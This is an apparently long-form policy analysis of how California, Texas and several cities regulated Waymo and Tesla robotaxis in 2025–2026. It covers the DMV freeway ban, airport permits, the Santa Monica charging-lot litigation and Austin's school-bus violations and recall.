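Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

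Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Riders could no longer reach San Francisco's airport by freeway that holiday weekend (SFist, 2026). No regulator seems to have ordered the pause, and the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* quotes the company calling such steps "proactive decisions".

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The software had either failed to recognise a construction zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, as quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Better detection would fix only the first problem, because a car that detects the cones can still drive between them if its software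 ranks another hazard as more dangerous.

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (2026). Waymo had updated how the software recognises scenes and plans routes, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

Just over three months later, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo on Interstate 280 appeared to try to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, holding back every lane to slow the traffic behind them. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, footage shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

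Accounts differ on when the incidents happened. Potter dates them to 5 and 6 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) puts both in the week of the order, and Maxwell dated the Interstate 280 video to 10 November. So the DMV acted either six days after the Burlingame incident or within about three days of it.

### What the DMV ordered

In April 2026, the California DMV announced new rules that it said let it limit an operator's fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions. Its *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for deployment permits, calls such limits "incremental enforcement measures", for cases that do not require a full suspension or revocation. One measure is to shrink the operational design domain, for example by removing a type of road. The order does not mention speed, but it says its list of measures is not exhaustive.

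The DMV found that Waymo's driverless cars were an "imminent hazard" on freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working. That finding let the DMV act without the usual 30 days' notice. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), on the local news site MyNewsLA, reports that the order changed both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, so Waymo can't test driverless cars on freeways either.

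| Waymo's activity in California | After 11 November |
|---|---|
| Driverless rides on freeways | Barred |
| Driverless testing on freeways | Barred |
| Freeway testing with a trained specialist aboard | Allowed |
| Driverless rides on other roads | Allowed |

A finding of imminent hazard requires severe injury to be substantially likely. Waymo said the encounters on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter notes that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, however close it comes to the crew. Road workers stand in closed lanes because they expect traffic to stay out, and one car at freeway speed could kill several of them.

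The case for the finding therefore depends on how bad a collision would be and on the repeated failure of Waymo's corrections. It is weaker on likelihood because the DMV's public statement didn't estimate how often the cars entered closures or how close they came to workers, so outsiders can't check whether an injury was "substantially likely". The finding looks reasonable as a precaution, but the legal test requires more than that.

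To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has not published a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle correctly, so its staff have wide discretion. After the July update failed, they have good reason to ask for more than another description of new software.

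The tests with a specialist aboard could supply some of the evidence, because they expose the software to real closures while a person is ready to take over. Suspending every permit would have ended those tests and left Waymo to rely on simulation, closed courses or roads in other states.

The restriction appears to be still in force as of 5 December 2026. Neither the DMV nor Waymo seems to have announced its end, and the DMV had given no timetable when Potter wrote on 18 November. There is no public sign that Waymo has asked for a hearing. The company has said it is working with state officials "diligently and responsibly" to resume freeway service, which suggests it is more likely to be preparing a submission than an appeal.

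### Why Waymo also stopped in Phoenix, Miami and Austin

The DMV has no authority outside California. Yet Waymo also withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other areas where it offered freeway rides, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo said its reason was to "evaluate our performance", in line with its "safety-first principles". Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In the statements that news outlets quoted, Waymo did not say that its cars elsewhere had the same fault, or that it feared lawsuits or bad publicity. Those explanations are inferences, and the evidence for them varies.

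Shared software is the best-supported explanation. Waymo's June recall covered cars across the country and treated the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents as one problem. If the updated software could still drive a car into a closure near Burlingame, Waymo had little reason to trust it near a closure in Phoenix. Local differences in signs and cones might matter, but Waymo would need to confirm that before relying on them.

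Liability would also have given Waymo a strong incentive to take the same course, though nothing public shows how much weight Waymo gave it. If a Waymo had injured a road worker in Arizona a week after the order, the worker's lawyers could have argued that the company kept operating despite knowing that a regulator had found the same kind of driving dangerous. An Arizona court would not have had to accept California's finding, but the finding would have made it hard for Waymo to claim surprise.

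The evidence that concern for its reputation influenced Waymo is mostly circumstantial. The Interstate 280 clip had spread widely before the public learned of the order, and Waymo, which needs permission to enter new cities, would not want a second clip from Miami. The company also said that it "took public feedback seriously" while working on fixes.

It is hard to say how much of the national pause California caused. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides in every market without a state order, so it might have done so again. But this time it does not seem to have stopped freeway service until the DMV acted. If Potter's dates are right, a Waymo was driving on Interstate 280 the day after the Burlingame incident, and the company had most of a week to stop on its own. If the incidents happened in the week of the order, the DMV may simply have acted first. Either way, the order probably brought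 the pause forward, and it gave Waymo a reason to extend the pause beyond California.

### A freeway ban or a full suspension?

The DMV could legally have suspended Waymo's whole driverless service just as fast, on the same finding. But a regulator may need less certainty to bar the cars only from freeways, because a mistake would slow some passengers' rides for a few weeks rather than shut down the service.

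A full suspension would have shut down a large service. In late 2025 Waymo said it provided more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, CBS News reported. Some of those passengers would have switched to human drivers, who have more crashes per mile than Waymo does, so a full suspension might have protected road crews but led to more injuries elsewhere. The freeway ban protects the crews and leaves most trips available.

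Trips still take longer under the ban. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026), published during the earlier pause, noted that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about journey times before Waymo got access to freeways. As a rough illustration, a 45-mile trip takes 45 minutes at an average of 60 mph on freeways, but an hour and 48 minutes at an average of 25 mph on surface streets. Few people would accept that on the way to an airport, so for the longest trips the ban is close to a suspension of service.

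A full freeway ban was the simplest limit that did not rely on the part of Waymo's system in doubt. The DMV might have closed freeways to Waymo only at night, when crews do much of their work, but that would have left daytime crews exposed. A ban only near planned closures would have depended on Waymo knowing where the closures were and routing its cars around them. The company had already tried to improve both, and two corrections had failed. A full ban is also easy to enforce, because any driverless Waymo on a freeway is a violation.

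The ban is a less suitable response to the Interstate 280 incident. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars respond properly to emergency vehicles before they return to freeways, but police also direct traffic on city streets, where the cars continue to drive. Mistakes are less dangerous at lower speeds, which is a fair reason to treat city streets differently. But if the software misread the patrol cars' manoeuvre, it could still make the same mistake there.

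A partial sanction also puts less pressure on the company. Waymo says it still serves more than half a million trips a week nationally, and it had already gone two months without freeways earlier in the year, so it can wait for the restriction to be lifted. The DMV benefits too, because it can keep the restriction in place until it has good evidence, without hundreds of thousands of stranded riders demanding a quick decision. If Waymo ignored the order or its cars began entering closures on city streets, the DMV could still suspend the rest of the service.

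### Six days before the public was told

The order took effect on Wednesday 11 November, but the DMV did not announce it until Tuesday 17 November. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) appeared at 10:25 that morning, and Waymo confirmed its national pause the same day. In 2023 the DMV had suspended Cruise and announced the suspension the same day.

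Assuming Waymo obeyed the order from the start, the six-day delay did not put California's road crews in greater danger. Riders, however, had no explanation for their longer trips. The more serious problem may have been in other states. Waymo has not said when it stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If it continued them during part of the delay, officials there had no public warning that California considered the same service an imminent hazard.

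The DMV may have wanted to give Waymo time to respond. Waymo had five days to request a hearing, so if it received the order on the 11th, the deadline was the 16th, the day before the announcement. The timing could be a coincidence. Either way, the DMV could have published the restriction sooner and noted that Waymo might contest it.

The deployment rules do not set a deadline for telling the public about restrictions. They require a company to notify the owners of affected vehicles, which helps people who have bought self-driving cars but not robotaxi passengers, road crews or city officials. By contrast, the DMV must give the public 30 days' notice before it approves an application for driverless deployment. Requiring immediate restrictions to be published within a day would be a modest addition, and it would let other states decide whether to act on the same evidence.

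## Airports, charging depots and land use as leverage

A California city can't license robotaxis, but it may own an airport their passengers want to reach, and it writes the zoning rules for the lots where the cars charge. San Francisco and San José have used their airports to set terms for Waymo that they couldn't impose on their streets. Santa Monica has tried to close two charging depots at night on land it doesn't own, and has succeeded for about two and a half weeks.

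### San Francisco's airport

Waymo was in talks with San Francisco International Airport (SFO) in 2023, but the airport turned it down (O'Kane, 2025, *Waymo cleared to offer robotaxi rides at San Jose airport*). San Francisco could not stop paid driverless rides on its streets that year, but it could refuse them at the airport.

The airport began admitting Waymo under Daniel Lurie, who became mayor in January 2025. A 30-day permit from 14 March 2025 let the company map the airport's roads. City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Gives Waymo Green Light to Map Roadways* (2025) lists the conditions: no more than two cars at a time, a human driver in control, no public passengers, and tracking data through the airport's existing geofence.

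The permit also banned the use of driverless cars to move "commercial goods" on airport property, according to Mission Local, which saw a copy. The Teamsters union had demanded the ban in return for not fighting the deal. It wanted to protect delivery drivers at companies such as UPS and was seeking similar limits in the state legislature. The ban had little effect on Waymo at the time, because the company was only making a map. The city's announcement of the next permit does not mention the ban.

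That permit, signed in September 2025, had three phases, which City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO* sets out:

1. The cars drive themselves with a trained specialist behind the wheel.
2. The cars run with nobody at the wheel and carry only Waymo employees and designated airport staff.
3. Waymo customers pay for driverless rides.

Waymo needed a further approval from the airport before the paid phase, according to KQED's *Lurie Gives Waymo Green Light to Prepare for Service to SFO*. Waymo therefore had to satisfy the airport, whereas at the state utilities commission (CPUC) San Francisco had to show why the company should not expand. The airport could keep Waymo at the second phase without revoking anything it had already granted. The city said the permit contained "strict safety and reporting conditions" but did not announce what data Waymo must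 provide or what result would stop the rollout.

The airport gave the last approval on 29 January 2026, initially for service to selected customers. San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026) puts the pick-up point at the Rental Car Center, which passengers reach from the terminals on the airport's AirTrain. This is inconvenient for people with luggage, but it keeps a new service away from the busiest kerbs. The airport service was still running in late October, according to McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*. Since the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November, they have been able to reach the airport only by slower roads.

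### San José's head start

KQED reported that San José's airport announced its robotaxi permit on 4 September 2025, while SFO was still negotiating terms. Robotaxi service at San José's airport opened to the public ten weeks later.

| | San José | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for driverless service | 4 September 2025 | Later in September 2025 |
| First public riders | 12 November 2025 | 29 January 2026, selected customers |
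| Pick-up at launch | Terminals | Rental Car Center |

San José didn't give up control in exchange for speed. It had prepared terms for driverless operators as early as April 2023 and revised them in April 2025. San José Mineta International Airport's *Exhibit H Autonomous Vehicle Operators* (2023) requires a company to:

- pay a fee for each pick-up and drop-off;
- send live data whenever a car crosses the airport's geofence, and a monthly list of trips with times, coordinates and a number plate or other vehicle identifier;
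- leave a pick-up point within ten minutes;
- keep idle cars from circling the airport's roads;
- get staff to the scene within an hour if a crash or other incident needs a person there;
- repay the airport for any towing.

If the tracking fails, the airport bills the company for an average day's trips, so the company does not save money from the fault. The airport may also audit the company's records and move the pick-up points at its own discretion.

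The one-hour limit is the most interesting term because San José secured by contract the kind of deadline that San Francisco had requested from the DMV without success. An hour is still a long time for a car to block an ambulance, and the limit applies only on airport property.

### Owner or regulator

San Francisco can refuse robotaxis at its airport but not on its streets, although it controls the land under both. California reserves control of traffic on public streets to the state, and a city may make its own traffic rules only where the legislature allows it. An airport is more like a shopping centre, whose owner decides which businesses may trade there and on what terms.

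The state's permit system allows for that choice. Waymo notified the CPUC in September 2025 that SFO had authorized its service, citing a condition of its state certificate as the reason for the notice (Waymo, 2025). Waymo would therefore struggle to argue that its state permit overrides an airport's refusal.

Federal law could still displace an airport's terms. Preemption applies to laws and regulations, though, and courts generally don't count an ordinary business decision as either. Under what lawyers call the market participant doctrine, a public body that buys, sells or rents as a private company would can usually set its own terms, unless Congress has said otherwise. Courts have had to decide when a contract is really a regulation in disguise:

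- **Wisconsin's boycott, 1986.** The state refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The US Supreme Court struck the policy down because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already dealt with.
- **Boston Harbor, 1993.** A Massachusetts agency required contractors on its harbour clean-up to accept a labour agreement. The Court allowed it, since a private owner might want the same protection against strikes on a big project.
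- **The Port of Los Angeles, 2013.** The port made trucking companies sign agreements that covered, among other things, where they parked when off port property. It backed them with criminal penalties for terminal operators who admitted unregistered trucks. The Court held that federal trucking law displaced the parking term and another on placards. The port had business reasons for both, but no private landlord can threaten people with jail.
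- **Los Angeles's airport, 2017.** The airport required companies that serve airlines to make agreements with unions to prevent strikes and other disruption. A federal appeals court ruled that the airport was acting as a market participant.

The outcome in these cases depends on whether the public body is protecting its own property or project, and whether it enforces the term by means that a private owner would also have. San José's ten-minute limit looks safe on both counts, because any owner of a crowded kerb would want one. But if San Francisco admitted Waymo to the airport only on condition that the company halved its downtown fleet, the city would be using the airport to govern streets that the state controls, much as Wisconsin used its purchases to govern labour relations.

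SFO's ban on commercial goods is harder to classify. It applied only on airport land, but it was meant to settle a union's objection to driverless delivery in general. The 2017 ruling would help the airport if it imposed the ban to avoid a labour dispute on its own property. No court seems to have ruled on a robotaxi company's airport permit yet.

### Santa Monica's fight over two charging lots

Santa Monica had to act as a regulator because the two lots on Broadway belong to a private company, SMF Property Holdings. In October 2023 the city gave Voltera Power permits to charge a fleet of driverless cars there 24 hours a day. Waymo began using the lots in November 2024. Neighbours soon complained of flashing lights, staff talking at night, queues in the alley and as many as 85 reversing beeps in a row, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse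 with surprise lawsuit*.

The noise was hard for the city to regulate. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities* reports that city staff measured the sound and found no breach of the city's noise ordinance. Federal rules require electric cars to make a sound when they reverse, so the city could not order Waymo to switch the beeps off. Waymo says it cut the beeping by more than 90% with a software change, after consulting federal regulators. It also planted bamboo and cypress around the lots and stopped cleaning cars overnight.

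The city turned to public nuisance law, which covers activities that unreasonably interfere with people's enjoyment of their homes. The city did not need to prove that any one sound was over a limit, and it could count the lights and traffic as well as the noise. On 18 November 2025 the council voted 6–0 to demand that the lots close from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m.

In December the city added ten specific demands, including a restriction on Waymo's cars driving within half a mile of the lots overnight. That restriction was probably legally the weakest of the city's demands, because it concerned driving on public streets.

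Waymo refused to close the lots and sued. It cited the 24-hour permits and a state law that limits local obstacles to electric car charging. It also said the city had confirmed in September that night charging could continue. Waymo blamed about 15% of the congestion incidents on a resident who allegedly blocked entrances and vandalized cars. Other residents had put traffic cones in the alleys or stood in front of the cars until a queue formed, which locals called "stacking the Waymos".

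| Date | What happened | Could the lots run overnight afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Waymo sues; the city files its nuisance claim on 24 December | Yes |
| 10 June 2026 | Judge refuses to let the landlord join the case as a defendant | Yes |
| 27 July | Judge grants a preliminary injunction, closing the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. until trial | No |
| 7 August | The same court refuses to pause the injunction | No |
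| 14 August | Court of Appeal pauses it temporarily | Yes |
| September | Court of Appeal extends the pause until it decides the appeal | Yes |

The trial judge, Bradley Phillips, accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the disturbance but found that their efforts had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance" (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*). To grant the injunction, Phillips also had to weigh the harm to each side. Residents were losing sleep, while Waymo could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day (City of Santa Monica, *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations*, 2026).

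Waymo argued that the order would harm its passengers too, since it might reduce service during the most dangerous hours on the road. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* (2026) gives figures that only partly support this argument. About 22% of serious pedestrian crashes in Los Angeles happen between 9 p.m. and midnight, but the lots could stay open until 11 p.m. Waymo's own research puts the worst period between midnight and 4 a.m., when the lots had to be closed. The company still had to show that closing them would take many cars off the road. When it asked Phillips to pause the injunction, it relied mainly on a statement from a marketing employee, which Phillips said appeared to be hearsay, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026).

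City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction pending challenge* (2026) points out that the Court of Appeal issued its August pause before the city had replied. The September order is a worse sign for the city, because by then the judges had read its arguments. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes the injunction as "overturned", but the order it quotes only suspends the injunction during the appeal. As of early December, there is no public sign of a settlement, a decision on the appeal or a trial verdict.

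### Setting terms before a depot opens

Santa Monica's best chance to limit the hours was in October 2023, before anyone had built a business around night charging, but even then it had few options. Los Angeles City Planning (2026) explains that state law limits a city's review of electric car chargers to health and safety. A city that finds evidence of a specific harm may require a use permit, but the permit's conditions must address that harm at the lowest possible cost. Noise that keeps people awake might qualify, though a city would have to predict it from plans.

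Cities can still write separate rules for fleet depots, which are much busier at night than a few public chargers. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Planning Code* (2022) made "Fleet Charging" a separate category of land use from public charging. The ordinance lets petrol stations convert to public charging without a conditional use authorization, which the planning commission grants or refuses case by case. It also requires planners to report each year on applications for both kinds of charging. LA County Planning (2026) has drafted a similar definition for places that mainly charge fleets.

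In August 2026, Culver City, near Santa Monica, considered a 45-day freeze on new fleet depots. Two council members voted for it, one opposed it as bad for business, and the mayor abstained, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026). California requires a four-fifths vote for an emergency zoning freeze, so a couple of reluctant members can block one.

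### What the cities got for it

San José's airport seems to have negotiated the best deal. It gets trip fees, live data and a response deadline without having to go to court. San Francisco has spent years trying to get comparable data about Waymo's cars on its streets. But the San José data covers only airport property, so it cannot show whether the cars block fire stations downtown.

Parking fines bring San Francisco money but give it little control over robotaxis. California holds a vehicle's registered owner responsible for parking penalties, so the city could ticket an empty Waymo long before police could cite one for an illegal turn. The fines averaged about $52,000 a month from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, while the number of tickets kept rising. Waymo can pay a fine and stop in the same place the next day. An airport has more control because it can move the pick-up point.

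San Francisco's refusal in 2023 helped keep paid driverless rides out of its airport until January 2026. The public benefit of the wait is unclear. The delay gave Waymo time to improve its cars, and the trial phases let airport staff observe them before customers rode in them, but the city has not reported that the trials found any faults. The airport's policy also changed under a mayor who wanted the service, so the protection the veto gave the public depended on officials' willingness to use it.

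Santa Monica won quieter reversing, less light from the cars and, judging by the dates of the court orders, 18 nights of closure at the charging lots. Waymo made most of the lasting changes under pressure from neighbours and the city, several of them before the lawsuit. The changes may have made the lots easier to live beside, but none was meant to change how the cars drive in traffic. If the closure returns, cars that used to charge on Broadway at night may have to drive empty to depots farther away, which would move some of the noise to other streets.

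## Austin: a city whose state forbids local rules

Texas bars its cities from regulating robotaxis, and until May 2026 the state did not require companies to have a permit to run them. Austin has had to rely on publicity, voluntary arrangements and requests. Its school district has no power over permits, but it had more effect on Waymo than the city did, largely because its buses carry cameras.

### The laws of 2017 and 2025

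The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017), which took effect on 1 September 2017, forbids cities and other local bodies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. (A franchise is a licence like the one a city might grant a taxi firm to trade on its streets.) The ban also covered state agencies, so for eight years the only conditions were those in the statute, such as insurance, registration and the ability to obey traffic law. Supporters said the industry needed the ban in order to grow, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

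The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, kept the ban on cities and gave the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) a permit to administer. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver now needs a state authorization. To get one, it must state in writing that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- complies with federal law, including vehicle safety standards;
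- can reach a stable stop if the driving system fails;
- is registered and insured.

The company must also give the state police agency a plan for how emergency crews can reach its staff, move the car and tow it. TxDMV must approve any application it has verified as complete. The authorization is free and never expires. Unlike California, Texas does not require test miles or a safety case. A company also does not need new approval to enter another city.

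The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the final rules came into force, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Operating without an authorization is now a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

### Suspending a Texas authorization

TxDMV can suspend a company immediately if it fails to keep its paperwork up to date. Acting on safety takes longer. The department must find that a vehicle is not in safe condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious bodily injury", which in Texas law means roughly an injury that risks death or leaves lasting damage. The statute then sets out these steps:

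1. TxDMV sends the company a notice with its evidence and a "reasonable period" to correct the fault.
2. The company corrects the fault and certifies that it has done so, explaining how.
3. If the company does not, TxDMV decides to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization.
4. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and TxDMV has ten more to complete it. The cars may keep running until the decision is final.
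5. The company can then request a hearing before a separate state office. If that office does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

When Waymo's cars drove into freeway closures near San Francisco, California's DMV barred them from freeways at once. If this had happened near Austin, TxDMV would have had to give Waymo time to fix the software first, and if Waymo had certified a fix, a restriction might never have taken effect. TxDMV could have argued that the fault was still there, but Waymo could have kept driving on freeways for up to 20 days after the department's decision. Waymo's national pause covered Austin anyway (Weaver 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

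There is no public sign that Texas had suspended or restricted any robotaxi company by early December 2026. The public can now report dangerous driving to TxDMV through a website that also shows which companies hold authorizations (TxDMV, 2026). But the department has said it is "unlikely" to act on anything that falls short of serious bodily injury. That threshold excludes most of what Austin complains about, such as blocked streets and cars that ignore a police officer's hand signals.

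### Tesla's launch

In June 2025, days before Tesla planned to start its robotaxi service in Austin, a group of Democratic state lawmakers wrote to ask the company to wait until September, when the new law would take effect. Tesla launched in June anyway. The service began with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The observers may have been a concession to safety worries, but no public evidence links them to the letter.

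The lawmakers asked Tesla to respect a law that the state was not yet ready to enforce. Waiting until September would have changed little, because Tesla would not have needed an authorization for another nine months.

Before the authorization existed, Austin had to ask companies how many cars they ran, and they had no legal duty to answer. When the state's register opened on 28 May 2026, it showed 42 Tesla vehicles in Texas and 577 for Waymo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

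Tesla has since added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel. The 2025 law exempts robotaxis from the rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors. Rides in Austin began in early September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the next day into whether the cars met federal rules, according to ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). Texas had relied on Tesla's own statement that they did. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, 285 of them added in a single day. Riders had logged only 518, so the register is a better guide to how many Cybercabs Tesla is allowed to run than to how many are in service.

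### The dashboard, the emails and the empty chair

Austin has recorded problems with driverless cars since 2023 and publishes them on an online dashboard. By March 2026 the dashboard listed 230, including collisions, near misses and blocked traffic. City staff compile the list from other departments' reports and calls to the 311 line, update it every Monday and pass the information to the companies. The city warns in *Autonomous Vehicles* that nobody has validated the reports and that the list may be incomplete.

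Austin's dashboard of self-driving car incidents seems to miss many collisions. The city recorded two in 2024, while The Texas Tribune counted nearly two dozen in the reports that companies filed with NHTSA. The dashboard is more useful for incidents without a crash, which NHTSA does not collect. Dallas does not provide its residents with such a record, according to the Dallas Observer (2026).

The city also has an informal version of California's emergency geofencing. When a serious emergency call comes in, its dispatch system automatically emails the robotaxi companies. *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a city presentation, describes the "expectation" that they will keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour, though no law requires this. After a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting on 1 March 2026, the company said it had changed its rules for major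 events to match or exceed the city's request, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Bad publicity seems to have got Austin roughly what California got through legislation, though Waymo can change its rules again without anyone's permission.

Training police to handle Waymo's cars has worked better than training the cars to handle emergency scenes. Austin's police know how to take over a stalled Waymo, and an officer moved the one blocking the ambulance within two minutes of reaching it. The fire department has offered to stage scenes with hoses and hand signals so that Waymo can test its cars, but in April a battalion chief, Matt Holmes, said the company had "yet to take us up on that".

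Holmes was speaking at a council hearing that Waymo had declined to attend. Five council members had invited the company in an open letter on 11 March, according to the Austin City Council's *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A Waymo manager, Shweta Shrivastava, told Axios Austin that such a forum was "probably not the most effective way" to discuss details. Waymo had already given city and state officials a confidential account of the ambulance incident, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). Private meetings may well be better for technical questions, but they leave residents unable to check what the company promised. California's regulators can demand answers as a condition of the permit, a power Austin's council lacks.

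### Why the cars passed school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off or the bus moves. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped correctly and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software had long been designed to keep cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. The release changed how it predicted other vehicles' movements. After that, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car past to get out of the way.

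| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of an incident in Georgia |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop running at certain hours |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it will stop, and whether it will file a recall |
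| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

In a letter, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote that Waymo was averaging 1.5 violations a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one video, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

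Waymo refused the district's request, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. The request was broad, covering more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. But limiting it to certain areas would have been hard, because school buses stop on ordinary streets all over the city.

### Did the fix work?

The district pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Some cars did not get the fix until 17 November, which weakens this evidence. A violation on 1 December is harder to attribute to that delay. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reported that the district said this violation showed the changes "did not resolve the issue".

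In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. A district official said that "another two or three violations" followed, according to testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature.

A different kind of failure occurred on 12 January 2026, when a car stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street and queried remote assistance about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A fix to the car's driving software could not have prevented this, because the car had correctly stopped and drove on because of the agent's answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student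 Passengers* (2026).

The district issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and early March. If each ticket represents one violation, about six violations came after the letter of 20 November, or roughly one every two school weeks. So the fix probably reduced violations by more than half but didn't end them. Waymo says it has received no school-bus ticket since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*), although schools were closed for part of that time.

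NHTSA is not yet satisfied, and its November 2026 inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. In Austin, most happened before, so NHTSA is presumably also counting incidents from elsewhere.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It may be right. On 12 January, five human drivers illegally passed the same bus. Testing the claim would require knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped bus, a figure NHTSA requested in December 2025. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers, by contrast, tend not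 to reoffend after a ticket. That comparison is a little unfair because a fleet of 300 cars encounters far more buses than one driver does. But the cars share their software, so Waymo should have known from the first ticket that all of them could have the same problem.

### What the bus cameras did

Austin's school buses have cameras that photograph any vehicle passing while the stop arm is out. The district's police can ticket from the recordings, and Texas lets them send the ticket to the company, so they avoided the problem California police had until July 2026. Waymo paid all 25 tickets on time. The fines did not change much, but after paying them, Waymo could not plausibly say it was unaware of the violations.

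The recordings were better evidence than San Francisco's fire reports had been. A camera records every stop, whether or not anyone complains. It also shows the bus, its signals and the passing car together, which leaves little to dispute. The district did not have to ask Waymo for the data.

NHTSA opened its investigation over one incident, before the district sent its letter. The district's cameras later provided evidence of a pattern. Four days after the letter, Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo, cited the letter's 19 incidents and asked about a recall. Eight days later, Waymo decided to issue a recall. The next day, NHTSA (2025) demanded every school district citation and Waymo's own video of each incident, with penalties of up to $139 million if Waymo failed to respond.

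The recall did not change any cars because all of them already had the fix, which Waymo had decided on three weeks before the letter. But it did put the defect on the federal record, along with Waymo's claim to have fixed it, which the 2026 inquiry is testing. The district is also a formal party to the NTSB's investigation, but it never got the halt during bus hours.

### Arizona's suspension of Uber in 2018

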